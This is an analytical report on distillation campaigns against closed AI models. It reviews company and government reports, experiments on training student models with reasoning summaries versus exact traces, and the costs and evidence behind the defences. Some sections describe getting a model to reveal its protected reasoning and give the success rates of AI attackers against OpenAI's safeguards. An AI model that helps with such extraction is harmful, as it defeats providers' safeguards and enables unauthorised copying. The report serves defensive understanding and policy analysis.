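Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit at every position, including those in its reasoning. They can also fine-tune the model, and no provider can change it without their knowledge. OpenAI has released such models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model for safety classification that it published in October 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. A customer who needs full scores for moderation can therefore get them from an OpenAI model, but not from the models OpenAI sells as its most capable.

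## Reports of distillation campaigns against closed models

Anyone trying to copy a closed model's skills can use only what its API or app returns. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three US security agencies reported that competitors, including several Chinese companies, had been collecting these outputs on a large scale to train their own models. The reporting companies and agencies call this adversarial or illicit distillation when the developer hasn't given permission. Their reports are the main public evidence of which outputs people want when copying a commercial model.

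### Answers, practice tasks and grades

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
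| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and understanding images; later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long, multi-step tasks |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

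Anthropic thinks the companies wanted good answers for a student model to imitate, as well as tens of thousands of new tasks on which a student could practise through reinforcement learning. In the second case, the outsider mainly wants Claude to write the tasks, and the student learns from its own attempts at them.

Anthropic's post doesn't mention logprobs. The closest thing to a score it describes is the rubric-based grading in the DeepSeek campaign, which used Claude as a reward model and required only text.

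Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were grades, but even 150,000 grades would be a small number for reinforcement learning. If a student model made eight attempts at each question, they would cover fewer than 19,000 questions. They would be more useful as training data for a separate grader, like the one in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, which was trained on a similar number of outputs.

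On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published an *Issue Brief* (2026) listing common distillation methods. These include collecting a model's reasoning traces, having it critique other reasoning, using it as a grader, generating synthetic training data, and training a discriminator. Chi and colleagues used a discriminator, a second model, to tell a student model's answers from GPT-5-Chat's.

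None of these methods uses logprobs. The Frontier Model Forum mentions access to a teacher model's internal probabilities only when it describes authorised distillation, such as a company shrinking its own model. Its entry on grading describes outsiders who want the model's full explanation of how it judges an answer, which suggests that a score alone isn't their main aim. The Forum gives no figures for how common each method is, and it notes that all of them also have harmless uses.

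Google's complaint involved far fewer requests. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, because an exchange could be anything from a single sentence to a long programming session. Neither figure shows how much useful training data the senders obtained.

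### Reasoning traces

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory's executive summary describes extracting reasoning as an advanced tactic but doesn't mention logprobs or numerical scores.

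The agencies' entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly list skills and kinds of training, such as legal work, mathematics, software engineering and reinforcement learning. They also list the models involved, including GPT-4o, which offered logprobs. Both companies could have collected logprobs along with GPT-4o's text, but the entries don't show whether they did. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with open weights, so API restrictions could not have kept Moonshot from getting its logits.

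OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) describes a campaign aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. The activity began in early July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. The operators got the model itself to reproduce protected reasoning as readable text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

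The 16,000 prompts were attempts, so they don't show how many traces the operators obtained. The number is much smaller than the millions of exchanges with Claude, but one reasoning trace can contain far more working than an ordinary answer.

If the accusations are true, these reports show that well-resourced companies thought text valuable enough to go to great trouble for it. They don't show that logprobs are useless for copying a large model. OpenAI's reasoning models generally return no logprobs when reasoning is on, so a campaign against their hidden reasoning could take only text. The reports also wouldn't include anyone who collected logprobs without being noticed.

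### What full reasoning adds to a summary

Providers usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Whether this protects the model depends on how much more a student model learns from the full reasoning. OpenAI tested this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026.

The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning.

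The scores below, in per cent, appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the experiment. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known software weaknesses, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test. The students could use up to about 520,000 tokens of reasoning, by a weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
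|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on exact traces did better in all four comparisons. But the student trained on summaries improved greatly with reinforcement learning and finished well ahead of where the other student had been before it. Its final scores were 73% and 80% of the other student's.

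The advantage also depended on how long the students could reason. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, while the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6. Perhaps the second student had learned from the exact traces to reason at greater length than the limit allowed.

OpenAI concludes that a student can learn skills beyond the original tasks from large numbers of exact traces, even when those tasks were legitimate. The teacher's cybersecurity work was defensive, while ExploitBench measures the ability to attack. But the reported scores don't include a student trained without a teacher, so it's unclear how much of either student's ability came from the teacher's text.

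Anthropic ran a similar comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%, or 89% as much. In both companies' tests, student models did worse when trained on summaries, but the summaries were still useful training material.

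This partly conflicts with the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, in which students trained on approximate traces caught up after reinforcement learning. Those students had at most 3 billion parameters and solved mathematics problems. OpenAI's students worked on cybersecurity and had a much larger reasoning budget, and a summary may contain less information than an approximate trace. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have narrowed the gap. OpenAI says it will test other students and training procedures.

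Exact traces may help most on hard tasks that need very long reasoning, but nobody has yet varied the task, the student and the amount of practice in a single experiment. Neither company compared training on logprobs with training on text, because each company's two students both learned from text.

### How much the new defences stop

OpenAI also measured how often its models gave up protected reasoning. Six AI models played the attacker, with only the information an outside user would have, and changed their approach according to the replies. These are the average success rates:

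| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. At those rates, the 16,000 prompts from July would have produced about 8,600 successes under the original safeguards and 32 under the new ones. But real distillers may be better or worse than the six AI models in the test, and they may use methods that the test left out. The two columns also differ in both model and safeguards, so the test can't separate the effects.

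OpenAI combines these safeguards with bans. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the company has been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. The number of banned accounts reflects how much enforcement OpenAI does but not how well it works, because the number rises both when detection improves and when more people attempt distillation.

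Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence from real traffic that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so it does not cover ordinary answers.

That range is wide, and the remaining tokens could still be useful. A distiller that previously extracted a billion reasoning tokens would still get 10 to 100 million, enough for 2,000 to 20,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each. The tiny student in Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment needed only 2,000 written solutions, although a company copying a frontier model would want far more.

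Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers have switched to methods it can't detect, that switch would appear in the estimate as a reduction in extraction.

These defences affect honest customers too. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests, but the company charges for blocked requests, and some developers had to update their software. It also turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. With GPT-6.2, a program that edits an earlier part of a conversation loses the reasoning that came after it, so the model may have to redo that reasoning, at extra cost. OpenAI didn't publish a rate of wrongful blocks, so it's hard to judge how its 0.2% affected legitimate users.

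OpenAI changed its rules at the same time. Its revised policies forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to create training data, grade or rank answers, or select data for a competing model. The ban on grading covers using a model as a source of scores, even if the student model is never trained on its answers.

The US agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter replies when they suspect distillation. The experiments on altered outputs suggest that this would be hard to do without harming customers suspected by mistake.

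### Who was responsible

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, which relied on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with its product plans. This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders can't check it because the underlying data aren't public.

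OpenAI has disclosed less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was related. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons, which is plausible, since details could help another group avoid detection. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply.

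The accusations are somewhat more credible because more than one company has made them. Just Security, a law and policy publication, treats OpenAI's disclosure to a House committee about DeepSeek as support for Anthropic's account. But the companies share technical indicators with each other, and Anthropic also shares them with the authorities, so several reports may rest partly on the same evidence.

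The agencies' advisory also has a problem with its dates. It lists the models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so GPT-5 can't have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates of the campaign are wrong. This is a reason not to rely on every entry in the lists, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

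China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry called them groundless in fact and law, and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique. That description is true, and the accusers agree with it. They object to the lack of permission, the fake accounts and the missing safeguards, which a general defence of the technique doesn't address.

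Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both use the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic argues that the Chinese labs' rapid progress doesn't show that export controls have failed, because it depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic may be right, but this explanation also serves its interests.

### How much distillation explains

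Correct attributions would not by themselves show that distillation explains the accused companies' progress. The three agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

The scale of the campaigns shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed.

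The White House made a more cautious claim in April 2026. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A student model can do well on popular tests and still be worse at unfamiliar work, so models that appear to match American ones may be substantially weaker.

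Independent commentators mostly accept that distillation is happening but question its importance. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, wrote in testimony to the US Senate that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies are distilling American models, but that distillation is far from the only factor in their progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions on AI models.

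The controlled experiments fit this middle position fairly well, since Javaheri and colleagues' student models did best with both distillation and reinforcement learning. A company that distils a stronger model can therefore gain a real advantage, but it still needs a capable model to start from, good practice problems and a lot of computing power. Anthropic itself notes that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.
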